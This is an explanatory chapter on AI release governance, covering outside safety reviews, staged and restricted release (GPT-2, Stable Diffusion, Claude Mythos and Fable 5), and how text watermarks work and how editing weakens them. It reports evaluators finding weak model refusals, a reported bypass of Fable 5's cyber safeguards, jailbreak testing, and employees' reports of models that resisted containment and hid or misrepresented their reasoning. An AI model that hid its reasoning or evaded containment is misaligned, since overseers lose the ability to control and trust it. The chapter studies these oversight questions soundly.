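SecureBio's review of GPT-6.2 Astra is a recent example of an outside evaluator finding a fault before release. OpenAI gave SecureBio access on 26 October 2026. OpenAI had trained the model to refuse harmful requests and added separate classifiers as a second layer of protection. It supplied several versions, including one with the classifiers switched off, and SecureBio asked that one for help evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. It refused only 2.1% of these requests, whereas earlier models tested the same way had refused them all. SecureBio reported this, and OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model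 four days later.

The classifiers had blocked all these requests, so the fault was in the backup layer. The fault still mattered, because the classifiers may sometimes fail and OpenAI can switch them off for trusted customers.

Safeguards also change after launch. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) records that the share of harmless prompts one Anthropic model answered jumped from about 37% to 57% in early November. A review therefore describes a product at one point in time, and monitoring has to detect later changes.

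### Recording the decision

The record of a review should state which misuses the reviewers considered, which versions they tested, what they found and what they left out. It should also name the person who approved the release and give their reasons. SecureBio's GPT-5.5 report, for example, discloses that SecureBio had one week's access and did not systematically test whether the safeguards would withstand a determined user.

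A company should decide which results would stop a release before it sees any, because it will then have less reason to explain away a bad one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) counts twelve developers that have published safety frameworks, which typically specify risk thresholds, when the company would pause and who is responsible. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues also propose that auditors state the assumptions behind their findings, so that a finding lapses when an assumption no longer holds.

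### Ethical review

Even a precise measurement of risk can't settle whether the risk is worth taking or who should bear it. Salesforce sought outside advice on these questions in 2019, before it released CTRL, a language model with 1.63 billion parameters. OpenAI was still withholding the largest version of GPT-2 at the time. Salesforce asked experts at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and civil society groups, to review CTRL, and its own team imagined ways that people might misuse it (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, *CTRL*, 2019). It then published all the trained models with a code of conduct, which it acknowledged had no legal force, and an email address for users to report how they were using CTRL.

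The review was a serious effort for its time and brought in people from outside the company before release. But the paper doesn't name the reviewers or describe their advice, so readers can't tell whether the review changed anything. It also doesn't say whether the reviewers could delay the release.

*Who sits on the panel.* Many organisations already have research ethics committees, but these usually review experiments rather than model releases. For example, an internal committee chaired by independent academics oversaw Google DeepMind's manipulation study, an experiment on human participants. For reviews of models, *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (Anderljung, Smith and colleagues, 2023), which proposed the ASPIRE conditions, calls for people from different institutions, cultures, demographic groups and disciplines, as well as specialists in the danger concerned.

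Outside reviewers usually can't delay a release. Developers take part voluntarily, except where the law requires testing, and they largely set the terms. A company could give a review panel this power by agreeing not to release a model without the panel's approval. A weaker option is to make the company answer the panel's objections in writing before launch. The company would still make the decision, but a warning would be harder to ignore. Panels also need time. Anderljung and colleagues recommended at least six months of outside scrutiny for frontier models, and SecureBio finished its GPT-6.2 Astra review in 18 days.

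To limit conflicts of interest, SecureBio never accepts payment that depends on the results. It asks some companies to cover its costs, takes no money from others, and discloses which arrangement applied. Brundage and colleagues would add standard contracts, so that companies can't choose an auditor for being lenient, and a waiting period for people moving between auditors and AI companies.

A generative model can harm people who never use it, such as someone whose photograph a stranger turns into a sexual image or someone who catches an engineered disease. Unlike participants in an experiment, these people cannot refuse to take part. Technical experts can estimate the harms, but nobody has chosen them to represent the victims. A panel reviewing an image generator could include a group that supports victims of image abuse, and one reviewing a voice model could include people who deal with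 fraud against the elderly. Patients' groups also have a claim to be heard, because too much caution can harm non-users too, for example if safeguards slow research on a treatment they need.

### Is review ceremonial?

Critics argue that a review means little when the developer pays for it, chooses the evidence or edits the report. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, said at a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". Brundage and colleagues warn that even outside auditors may start to rubber-stamp a company's work if they compete for its business, and say this happened in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. The Future of Life Institute (2025) recorded one arrangement in which evaluators could publish independently,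 but only after the company had reviewed and possibly redacted their findings.

The GPT-6.2 Astra review is good evidence against the strongest version of this objection. SecureBio chose its own methods, found a weakness and got it fixed before release. However, OpenAI could correct that weakness within days, so the review doesn't show what would happen if a reviewer found a problem that would delay a launch by six months.

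Redaction is a more manageable problem, because some details would help someone misuse the model. SecureBio allows developers to remove confidential business information but not unfavourable results, and it states whether any cuts affect its conclusions. In one case, METR went further by reading a developer's unredacted document and commenting publicly on whether the cuts were reasonable. Readers then have to trust the evaluator's account of the cuts rather than the developer's.

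The problem of developers paying their own auditors is harder to solve. Brundage and colleagues suggest that insurers, a fund run by a regulator or a levy on the industry could pay instead, though they find too little evidence to recommend one option. The developer would still control access to its models. Even an evaluator that takes no money from the company needs its cooperation to see the next model, and so has a reason to be tactful about the current one. A right to test the model and publish the findings would probably make evaluators more independent than a different source of funding would.

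## Choosing how widely to release a model

Once a developer decides that a model is fit for some use, it has to decide who may use it. Wider access lets more people experiment but usually leaves the developer with less control.

| Option | Who can experiment | What the developer can monitor | Can the developer reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Its own staff | All use, if it watches its own people and systems | Yes, unless someone steals the weights |
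| Selected partners | Organisations it invites | Use on its own servers, but little if partners hold copies | Mostly, by ending access |
| Vetted researchers and professionals | Applicants who pass its checks | Requests and answers, linked to a known person or organisation | Yes, for one user or for all |
| Monitored public service | Almost anyone, within the safeguards | Requests and answers, though often not who is really asking | Yes, within hours |
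| Open weights | Anyone with suitable hardware | Almost nothing | No |

A developer can combine these options by giving different groups the same model with different safeguards. It can also use staged release, widening access in steps or releasing successively stronger versions while watching the effects. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) gives no standard length for a stage, because research on a model's social effects can take weeks to years.

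Even releasing a model as a hosted service is only partly reversible. The company can close an account, but it can't recall a fake video that the user has already posted. Competitors can also copy some of a model's ability by training their own models on its answers, which is called distillation.

### GPT-2 in 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs. At first it released only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, because it feared that people would use the larger ones for fake news, impersonation and automated abuse. It then released versions with 355 million parameters in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November.

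OpenAI used the time to let four outside institutions study the larger models. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) describes the results. Researchers at Cornell University showed people fake news stories hand-picked from the models' best output. Readers found stories from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time and stories from the two larger versions credible about 75% of the time, similar to real New York Times articles. A second study, without hand-picking, found that the last increase in size made less difference than the one before it. Withholding the largest model therefore achieved little once the second-largest was public.

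A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 further on writings from different extremist ideologies, and the resulting models produced text consistent with each one. The University of Oregon worked on tests for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could still detect GPT-2's text after the model had been trained further.

OpenAI also monitored forums where people had organised disinformation and hate campaigns. It found some talk of misusing GPT-2 and a few explicit plans, but no clear sign that anyone had carried them out. This is weak evidence that staged release prevented harm, because state-backed groups are hard to observe and GPT-2 may not have been good enough to be worth abusing, since people still had to check its output.

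Critics accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to get attention and of denying academics the model they needed to check its claims. Others doubted that withholding the model could work. Students at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that they could, and a student in Munich built a replica but decided not to publish it. In September Keskar and colleagues published CTRL, which was slightly larger than any version of GPT-2. Solaiman and colleagues conceded that secrecy was no longer workable, because motivated people could reproduce the results.

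### Stable Diffusion in 2022

Stability AI planned a shorter staged release for its image generator, Stable Diffusion, in August 2022. It offered a hosted version first and meant to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*. The official open release came the same month.

The model ran on an ordinary gaming computer, and people quickly built on it. Volunteers wrote free interfaces and plug-ins for image editors. Hobbyists taught the model a new face or drawing style from a handful of pictures, and researchers added ways to control a figure's pose with a sketch. One project retrained it on pictures of sound waves so it could make music. Much of this would have been difficult or impossible if people could only use the model through a company's website.

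The same freedom helped abusers, who could switch off the published software's filter for sexual images with a small change to the code. People made sexual images of real women without their consent, and offenders used open image models to make pictures of child sexual abuse. In November 2022 Stability AI released a second version after removing much of the sexual material from the training data. Many users complained and stayed with the first version, which the company could not recall.

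### Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic expected other developers' models to have similar abilities soon and wanted to give defenders a head start. It committed up to $100 million in free use of the model.

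Independent software developer Simon Willison thought the restriction sounded necessary (*Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, 2026). Others were reminded of GPT-2's staged release. InfoQ (2026) describes a Reddit discussion about whether the announcement was marketing. A sceptic quoted by Marcus in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* objected that outsiders couldn't evaluate the model. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* warned that one private company now held ways to break into much of the world's software, which gave it great power and gave thieves a strong reason to steal the model's weights.

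Some outside evidence did become available. Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview and found it more capable than earlier models, with significant improvement on multi-step simulated cyberattacks (*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*). In June 2026, Epoch AI assessed two abilities separately (*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*).

The first was writing code that exploits a known flaw. Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks and put Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the existing trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Sceptics who had judged the two models equal were relying on results from an earlier version of Mythos Preview or on tests where both models scored close to the maximum.

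The evidence was less clear for the second ability, finding unknown flaws. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic's credits had also paid for a lot of extra searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already checked their code with other AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms.

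On this evidence, Anthropic had good reason to restrict the model, mainly because of its skill at exploiting software flaws. Epoch AI concluded that if access were wide, organisations would have to patch software much faster to avoid a rise in successful attacks. The seven-month estimate suggests how long the restriction could have helped, since other models would reach the same level by about November if the trend continued.

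Between April and June, Anthropic said that no developer it knew of had safeguards strong enough for a general release. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5 to the public, changing its position in less than three months, as Axios noted in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which had its cyber safeguards removed and initially went only to Glasswing partners. Fable 5 uses classifiers to detect requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts at distillation. Anthropic routes these requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notifies the user. It reported at launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. It also began keeping business customers' data for 30 days to detect attacks spread over many requests. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal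 jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities, and found none, but the AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test.

Three days after the launch, the US government imposed the export controls that took both models offline. It had learned that Amazon researchers could get Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models could do the same. It nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time, and access returned on 1 July. The classifier also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

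Hosting made this repair possible, but it also let one government order cut off every customer at once. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that a narrow bypass didn't justify recalling a product, and that applying the same standard to other companies would halt nearly all new releases.

### The debate about internal use

By November some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI thought that even a monitored service was too wide a release for their newest models. Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the discussions for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. They described models that were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests and that sometimes hid their reasoning or misrepresented it. Some wanted to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and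 others wanted to stop training new ones.

A model kept internal can still be useful. The company's own researchers could use it to work on open problems in mathematics, for example. The company could also sell products for science or business that draw on the model without giving customers the model itself.

However, restricting models to internal use mainly protects against misuse by outsiders, while the employees were worried about the models' own behaviour. Unreleased models were behind the Hugging Face hack. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases. Internal use would also give a few companies sole use of the best research tools and prevent outside scientists from checking how dangerous the models are. If the employees are right about control, the companies also need to restrict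 what the models can do internally.

### The arguments for wide access and for restriction

Outside researchers study questions that a developer may lack the time or desire to answer. Some of their work, such as tracing how a model represents a concept internally, requires access to the model's weights. Dean Ball, whose plan for private certifiers would cover frontier developers, says open models help competition, open science and the spread of the technology. In 2025 Ball thought these benefits probably outweighed the marginal risk even for frontier models, but warned that this could change with the next generation.

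Wide access also lets more people find faults. Fable 5 went through thousands of hours of testing before launch, yet the Amazon bypass still became known within days. This is imperfect evidence for public release, because Amazon was also a Glasswing partner and may have had access anyway. The curl case is better evidence that outsiders can correct a developer's claims, because the maintainers could compare Mythos Preview with tools they already used.

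Restricting a model's release can distort competition. Several of the world's largest technology companies could use Mythos Preview to secure their products while most smaller rivals had to wait. Anthropic reduced this problem by giving access to open-source maintainers and donating $4 million to open-source security groups, but it still decided who got access first.

Open models are valuable for education too. Students learned enough from public information to rebuild GPT-2.

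The best argument for restricting a model's release is that some abilities could do serious damage before anyone had time to respond. Mythos Preview, for example, could turn known flaws into working attacks much faster than most organisations install patches. Some sceptics replied that GPT-5.5 had launched with similar test scores and caused no catastrophe. That launch is weak evidence about what would happen if someone published the weights of a stronger model, because GPT-5.5 ran as a service with safeguards and was weaker than the version of Mythos Preview that partners received.

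GPT-2 is the best example of caution that may have been unnecessary. Stable Diffusion shows that a developer can underestimate a model's harm and then have no way to limit it. Because the second mistake lasts longer, there is good reason to demand stronger evidence of safety before publishing a model's weights than before offering it as a service, but not to withhold every new model indefinitely.

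### Compromises

*Identity-checked access.* Anthropic now offers security professionals three levels of access to its models with fewer restrictions, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out.

| Level | Who can apply | Examples of permitted work | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Individuals and organisations | Analysing malware, confirming flaws | Two days |
| Red Team | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Two weeks |
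| Specialized | Organisations, up to 25 users | Testing power grids or bank transfer systems | None; reviewed with the US government |

Applicants verify their identity or their business, describe their work and normally agree to let Anthropic retain their data. Higher levels of access require more proof. A small testing firm may need a year-old business registration, two certified testers and a recent client document. OpenAI runs a similar programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. By default, GPT-5.5 will not write an exploit for a known flaw, but it will for a verified user. According to SecurityBrief UK, individuals who use the most permissive models must also turn on stronger account security, which makes it harder for a criminal to take over a trusted account.

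These schemes let a company answer a security team's prompt while refusing the same prompt from a stranger. But they suit established firms best. A talented student can apply only for Anthropic's lowest level, which doesn't include writing exploits, and must submit an official photo ID and perhaps a selfie. Persona, a contractor, holds these images, and Anthropic can view them, for instance to review an appeal. Anthropic can also withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Allowing appeals to an independent body would make the schemes fairer.

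OpenAI's agreements with its GPT-2 research partners show what a developer may ask in return for early access. Partners had to report every four weeks and submit any manuscript 30 days before sending it to a publisher. They needed OpenAI's approval to publish, which it could refuse only on safety grounds. OpenAI limited its own liability but left the partners' liability unlimited, which could deter a small university group. Negotiating each agreement separately also took a lot of work. Solaiman and colleagues suggested vetting researchers once for access to several models, but warned that each additional partner made a leak more likely.

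*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes a neutral "staged release board" that would choose who gets early access to a model, so that researchers depend less on the developer's goodwill. This would be particularly useful for questions that matter more to the public than to the developer, such as whether a model treats some groups worse than others.

A researcher who tries in good faith to break a public model's safeguards may violate the company's terms of service, and the company could close the researcher's account or sue. In 2022 the US Justice Department said it would not charge good-faith security researchers with hacking, but that policy doesn't bind companies and may not cover tests for bias or privacy problems.

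A company can fill some of this gap with a safe harbour, a promise not to sue or ban testers who follow published rules. The rules might require testers to avoid other people's private data and to report a dangerous fault privately before publishing it. Critics worry that criminals would pose as testers. Registering tests in advance would help, and the promise wouldn't protect anyone who used a fault to cause harm.

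After the June shutdown, Anthropic opened a programme for researchers to report ways around Fable 5's cyber safeguards. It is also working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a shared scale for rating these bypasses. The draft rates a bypass by how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps, how much work it takes to use and how easily someone could find it. A shared scale could stop a minor finding from triggering another shutdown. It doesn't protect people who report bypasses, so companies should also publish a safe harbour.

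A developer can host a model first and publish the weights later. The delay helps if someone can use it to prepare. Software maintainers can use the time to fix flaws, but people whose photographs might be turned into sexual images have no similar way to protect themselves. A hosted trial can also mislead, because it shows how much misuse occurs with safeguards that won't apply once the weights are public.

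### Publishing Alder now or waiting three months

Northgate, the invented company from earlier examples, has a new version of Alder that is good at exploiting software flaws. It can publish the weights now, or host Alder for three months and then decide whether to publish them. The comparison uses these assumptions:

- In 12 months another developer will publish an equally capable open model, after which Northgate's choice makes no difference.
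- Open weights would give users and researchers $10 million a month more in benefits than the hosted service.
- Without safeguards, criminals would use Alder to cause extra damage of $4 million a month (80% likely) or $60 million a month (20% likely).
- The hosted service prevents 75% of that damage.
- Three months of testing would reveal which damage figure is right.

Hosting Alder for the whole year is the baseline for each option. Compared with that, publishing it adds $10 million in benefits each month. It also adds $3 million in damage a month if the damage is low, for a net gain of $7 million, or $45 million if the damage is high, for a net loss of $35 million.

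Publishing now therefore gains $84 million over the year in the low-damage case and loses $420 million in the other, which gives an expected loss of $16.8 million. If Northgate waits, it publishes only in the low-damage case and gains $7 million a month for nine months. The expected gain is 80% of $63 million, or $50.4 million.

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Publish now ($ million) | Wait, then decide ($ million) |
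|---|---|---|
| None | −16.8 | +50.4 |
| The service prevents only 40% of the damage | +47.0 | +60.5 |
| Testing mistakes high damage for low half the time | −16.8 | +18.9 |
| The other open model arrives in 4 months | −5.6 | +5.6 |
| High damage is only 2% likely | +73.9 | +61.7 |

Waiting is better in every row except the last. With the other assumptions unchanged, publishing now is better if the probability of high damage is below about 5%. If the other open model is only four months away, that threshold rises to about 13%, because Northgate has less time to benefit from what it learns.

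The benefit of waiting also depends on keeping the weights secure. If they leaked after 12 days, as Stable Diffusion's did, the expected loss would be about $16 million, almost the same as if Northgate had published them on the first day.

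## Marking text while it is being generated

A company that runs its model as a service controls the decoder, the software that picks each token, and can use it to mark everything the model writes. Google marks text from Gemini this way, and Anthropic and OpenAI started in 2026. The companies change only where the decoder gets its random numbers, and they add no hidden characters or extra words.

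A marking decoder calculates its random numbers from a secret key, so anyone with the key can recalculate them later, which nobody can do with the numbers an ordinary decoder draws. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) compares this to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of a die. The players notice no difference, but someone who has a record of the moves and knows pi can work out that the game probably used its digits.

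The procedure has four steps.

1. The software takes the last few tokens of the text so far, for example the last three.
2. It puts them and the secret key into a pseudo-random function, a formula whose results look random but are always the same for the same input. The function assigns a number to every token the model might write next.
3. The decoder combines these numbers with the model's probabilities to choose the next token.
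4. Later, a detector goes through a passage, recalculates the numbers for each position and tests whether tokens with favourable numbers turn up more often than chance would explain.

A basic detector needs only the key and the text, not the model or the prompt. Human writing is unrelated to the key, so favourable numbers turn up in it only as often as chance predicts. The methods below differ mainly in how they carry out step 3.

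### Aaronson's method

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working at OpenAI, proposed a method in 2022 that leaves the model's probabilities intact. The pseudo-random function gives each token a number r between 0 and 1. The decoder then picks the token with the largest r^(1/p), where p is the probability the model assigned to that token.

In the customer-service example from the first section, the text so far is "refund order please", and the model has four possible next tokens. The values of r here are invented.

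| | Look up | Escalate | Ask | Deny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's probability, p | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 |
| Number from the key, r | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.97 |
| r^(1/p) | 0.237 | 0.594 | 0.015 | 0.201 |

The system escalates the case. Denial had the highest r, but its probability is so low that the formula raises r to the power of about 53, which leaves only 0.201.

This rule picks each token with the right probability, as a short proof shows. If r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance that r^(1/p) is below some value x is x^p. A token with probability p and value x wins only if all the other tokens' values are below x. The other tokens' probabilities add up to 1 − p, so the chance of this is x^(1−p). The token's own density at x is p·x^(p−1), and multiplying the two gives p for every x. Integrating over x from 0 to 1 therefore gives a total chance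 of exactly p.

To test a passage, the detector recalculates r for each token and scores it as −ln(1 − r). In this example, "escalation" scores 2.30. *TextSeal2* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) explains that scores in unmarked text follow a known distribution with an average of 1, so the total for 200 tokens should be near 200, with a standard deviation of about 14. Marked text scores higher because the model tends to choose tokens with a large r. When it chooses between two equally likely tokens, the chosen token scores 1.5 on average, and with ten it scores 2.93. When only one token is possible, the average is 1, the same as for human writing.

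### The green list

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that uses the key and the preceding tokens to make a new random division of the vocabulary into a green list and a red list at each position. The software adds a bonus to the model's score for each green token before the softmax step, and the decoder then draws a token as usual.

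Suppose that "escalate" and "ask" are green in the refund example and the bonus is 1. Their scores rise from 1.35 and 1.0 to 2.35 and 2.0, while the other two scores stay at 2.5 and −1.0. The combined probability of the two green tokens rises from 0.344 to 0.588. The model can still choose a red token when it is clearly the right one.

The detector counts green tokens. In a passage of 200 tokens with half the vocabulary green, unmarked text should contain about 100. The standard deviation is the square root of 200 × 0.5 × 0.5, which is √50, or about 7.07. If the detector finds 130 green tokens, the passage is 30 above expectation, and

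z = (130 − 100) / √50 = 30 / 7.07 ≈ 4.24.

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* suggests flagging a passage when z is above 4, a threshold that about 3 in every 100,000 unmarked passages would exceed by chance. This passage would be flagged. A strict version of the method, which allows only green tokens, needs 16 tokens to reach z = 4, because (16 − 8) / √4 = 4.

The disadvantage is that the bonus changes what the model writes. In the example, it cuts the probability of looking up the order from 0.637 to 0.400. If the other two tokens are green instead, that probability rises to 0.814. The two cases average 0.607 rather than 0.637, so the distortion doesn't cancel out. A larger bonus makes the mark easier to detect but also distorts the text more.

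### Tournament sampling in SynthID-Text

Google DeepMind published SynthID-Text in *Nature* in 2024. The decoder samples several candidate tokens from the model's probabilities, possibly with repeats, and runs a knockout tournament among them. In each round, the key and the preceding tokens determine a score of 0 or 1 for every token in the vocabulary. The decoder pairs up the candidates, and the higher-scoring token in each pair advances, with ties broken at random. The last candidate left becomes the next token.

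A single round with two candidates shows where the signal comes from. Suppose the model finds "overcast" and "grey" equally likely, and the key gives "overcast" a 1 and "grey" a 0. "Overcast" wins unless both candidates are "grey", so its probability is 75% instead of 50%. In another context the key may give "grey" the 1 and "overcast" the 0, or give both words the same number. Across all contexts each word still comes up half the time, but 62.5% of winning words have a 1, compared with 50% of words in unmarked text. More rounds add more evidence. Sander and colleagues tested versions with up to 30 rounds. Thirty rounds would require over a billion candidates, but the software can calculate the result without drawing them.

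Google uses the method in Gemini and has released it as open source, including a version for the widely used Hugging Face Transformers library, so other developers can add it to their own models.

Anthropic's watermark is also a version of SynthID-Text. In its August 2026 account, the company said that the mark carries no information about the user, organisation or conversation, and that it would apply worldwide because Anthropic had no durable way to limit it by region. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* now lists models from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2 as supporting the watermark. Neither document gives detection rates, so outsiders must judge the method from tests of SynthID-Text on other models.

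### textGrain and its entropy budget

OpenAI's method, textGrain, limits how much of each token choice the key can determine, and sets that limit as a fraction of the token's entropy. With a limit of 50%, a token with 1.39 bits of entropy, as in the refund example, would keep at least half of those bits as ordinary randomness.

This method is more complicated than the other three. At each position, the software uses the key and the preceding tokens to sort the vocabulary into blocks and produce a table of random numbers, with one row per block and several columns. It then assigns a probability to every cell, favouring cells with high numbers as far as the budget allows, while keeping every column equally likely and each block's total probability the same as the model's. The key selects a column. The decoder then uses fresh random numbers to draw a block from that column and a token from that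 block.

For example, in a table with two equally likely blocks and two columns, a budget of zero gives each block a 50% chance in both columns, so the key has no influence. With a larger budget, one column might split the blocks 80/20 and the other 20/80, which still averages to 50/50. Once the key has selected a column, 0.72 of the original 1 bit of entropy remains, so this split uses a budget of 28%. With a budget of 100%, the key would determine the block completely.

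The detector looks up the number for each token's block in the selected column, then scores it much as Aaronson's method does. *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee, 2026) proves that textGrain with a fixed number of columns is harder to detect than Aaronson's method when the model has little choice of token or people have edited the text heavily. The result concerns very long texts in which the model nearly always writes the most likely token. In unedited text of n tokens, Aaronson's mark remains detectable if the probability of any other token shrinks more slowly than 1/n. textGrain has a stricter condition, because the probability must shrink more slowly than 1/√n. The paper also shows that an entropy budget doesn't have to cause this loss, because a different design with the same budget avoids it.

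This is a theoretical limit, and experiments on ordinary answers show a smaller difference between textGrain and other methods. OpenAI said that textGrain matched or exceeded the other methods it tried, including SynthID-Text, but published no figures for the comparison. Sander and colleagues at Meta compared several methods on 200-token answers from an open model. They adjusted the results so that each method left the same variety between answers, and set the false positive rate at 0.1%.

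| Method | Marked answers detected, ordinary generation | Marked answers detected, speculative decoding |
|---|---|---|
| SynthID-Text | 89% | 50% |
| textGrain, OpenAI's recipe for speculative decoding | 89% | 84% |
| TextSeal2, Meta's own method | 91% | 89% |

Speculative decoding is a common way to speed up a model. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them together and replaces everything from the first token it rejects. The replacement tokens can lose the mark or carry a different key's mark, so detection often falls. OpenAI's method preserves most of the signal but accepts fewer drafts, producing 5% fewer tokens in each round. TextSeal2 avoids this reduction. The researchers had an interest in their own method doing well, and they had to rebuild textGrain because OpenAI had not released its code. But the large drop for SynthID-Text suggests that a watermark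 can perform well in a laboratory and much worse in a fast commercial service.

### What "distortion-free" means

Researchers call a watermark distortion-free if, averaged over all possible keys, every token keeps the probability that the model gave it. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *TTMARK*, write the condition as

E_k[P_w(x | text so far, k)] = P(x | text so far),

where k is the key, P the model's probability for token x, P_w the probability with the watermark, and E_k the average over keys. Aaronson's method, SynthID-Text in its distortion-free form and textGrain all meet this condition. The green list doesn't.

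However, a provider does not draw a new key for every answer, and with one fixed key the condition guarantees less than it seems to. Suppose 1,000 customers send the same refund request to a system that uses Aaronson's method. With the key in the earlier table, the system escalates all 1,000 cases, whereas an unmarked system would escalate about 202. With another key, the system might look up the order every time. About 63.7% of keys would lead to a look-up and 20.2% to escalation, so the average over keys exactly matches the unmarked system, even though each key always gives the same answer to this request.

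The effects of these numbers also mostly average out within a long text, because the preceding tokens keep changing and each new combination produces new numbers. They average out less well when the same three tokens recur, because the key produces the same numbers again, and the model may repeat itself more than it otherwise would. Sander and colleagues found that, in long stretches of reasoning, 16% of positions repeated an earlier three-token sequence when the model answered general questions, and 34% did when it wrote programs. SynthID-Text can handle this by sampling normally whenever a sequence recurs, which preserves the probability of the whole answer as well as that of each token.

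The guarantee that a watermark is distortion-free covers one answer at a time. *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) defines its version of the guarantee as exact for a single query to the model. Several answers to the same prompt can still be more alike than they would be without a watermark.

Adding fresh randomness makes the answers more varied but weakens the mark. Sander and colleagues prove that no distortion-free method can gain more evidence from a token than the entropy the key removes from it. An entropy budget therefore also limits how detectable the text can be.

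### Why some texts carry little signal

Low-entropy text leaves little room for a watermark. Anthropic gives the example of a sentence about Isaac Newton's most famous work, the *Principia*, where the next word has to be "Mathematica", so the key cannot affect the choice. The same is true of the answer to a sum and of much computer code, where a different symbol would break the program. Code comments, which are written for human readers, leave more room.

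Text marked with Aaronson's method is much easier to detect when the model has a real choice between tokens. A passage of 200 unmarked tokens has an expected total score of 200. If the model chooses each token from two equally likely options, the marked text should score about 300, which is seven standard deviations higher. If only one token in ten offers such a choice and the rest are forced, the expected score is 210, less than one standard deviation above 200. A typical passage of this kind would need about 2,200 tokens to cross a threshold with a 1% false positive rate.

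Tests on real models show the same pattern. Tsur, Long and colleagues (2025) identify coding as particularly difficult in *HeavyWater and SimplexWater*. On short programming problems, Sander and colleagues detected SynthID-Text in 50% of answers and textGrain in 46% after 256 tokens, at a false positive rate of 0.1%. On competition mathematics with speculative decoding, even TextSeal2 had a detection rate of only 41% after 2,048 tokens. OpenAI also found much lower detection rates for mathematics than for psychology.

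Proofreading leaves little signal for a similar reason. When someone asks Claude to correct only grammar and punctuation, nearly all the words it returns are the person's own. The mark can exist only in the corrections, and there may be too few of them to detect it. A translation leaves more signal because Claude chooses every word, even though a person wrote the original.

Longer passages are easier to detect because the signal grows in proportion to the number of tokens, while the random variation grows only with its square root. In OpenAI's October 2026 tests on text about psychology, the detection rate was about 80% for 200-token passages. Rijo reports that it rose to about 95% at 400 tokens, again at a target false positive rate of 1%. If the scores follow a normal curve, a rate of 80% at 200 tokens implies about 98% at 400. OpenAI's measured rate was slightly lower, perhaps because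 some passages offered less choice of tokens than others. The same calculation gives only about 23% for a 50-token passage, roughly the length of a short product review.

Stricter thresholds also reduce detection. Chen and colleagues detected SynthID-Text in 71.8% of passages at a false positive rate of 0.1%, but in only 50.3% of the same passages at 0.001%. They raised detection at the stricter rate to 73.2% by marking tokens in pairs, which lets the key use choices spread over two tokens. Detection also improves when the detector gives less weight to tokens that the model had little choice about, so that they don't obscure the signal from the rest. The detector has to run a second language model to estimate how much choice there was for each token. In Sander and colleagues' tests, this weighting raised detection by between 4 and 23 percentage points on 200-token answers.

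Because each provider has its own key, checking whether any AI system produced a text requires several tests, and each test adds a chance of a false alarm. Ten independent tests, each with a 1% false positive rate, would together wrongly flag nearly 10% of human texts. Phan, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance*, recommend that developers report the false positive rate across all the keys in use, not just one.

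Phan and colleagues also describe using marks to detect whether a competitor has copied a company's model through distillation. Short or weakly marked texts are less of a problem here because the company can combine evidence from thousands of outputs. A signal too faint to identify one answer may then be clear, provided the outputs are sufficiently independent.

### What editing does to the mark

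OpenAI's detector found the mark in 92% of passages before editing. The rate fell to 66% when the testers replaced 10% of the words, and to 17% when they replaced 25%.

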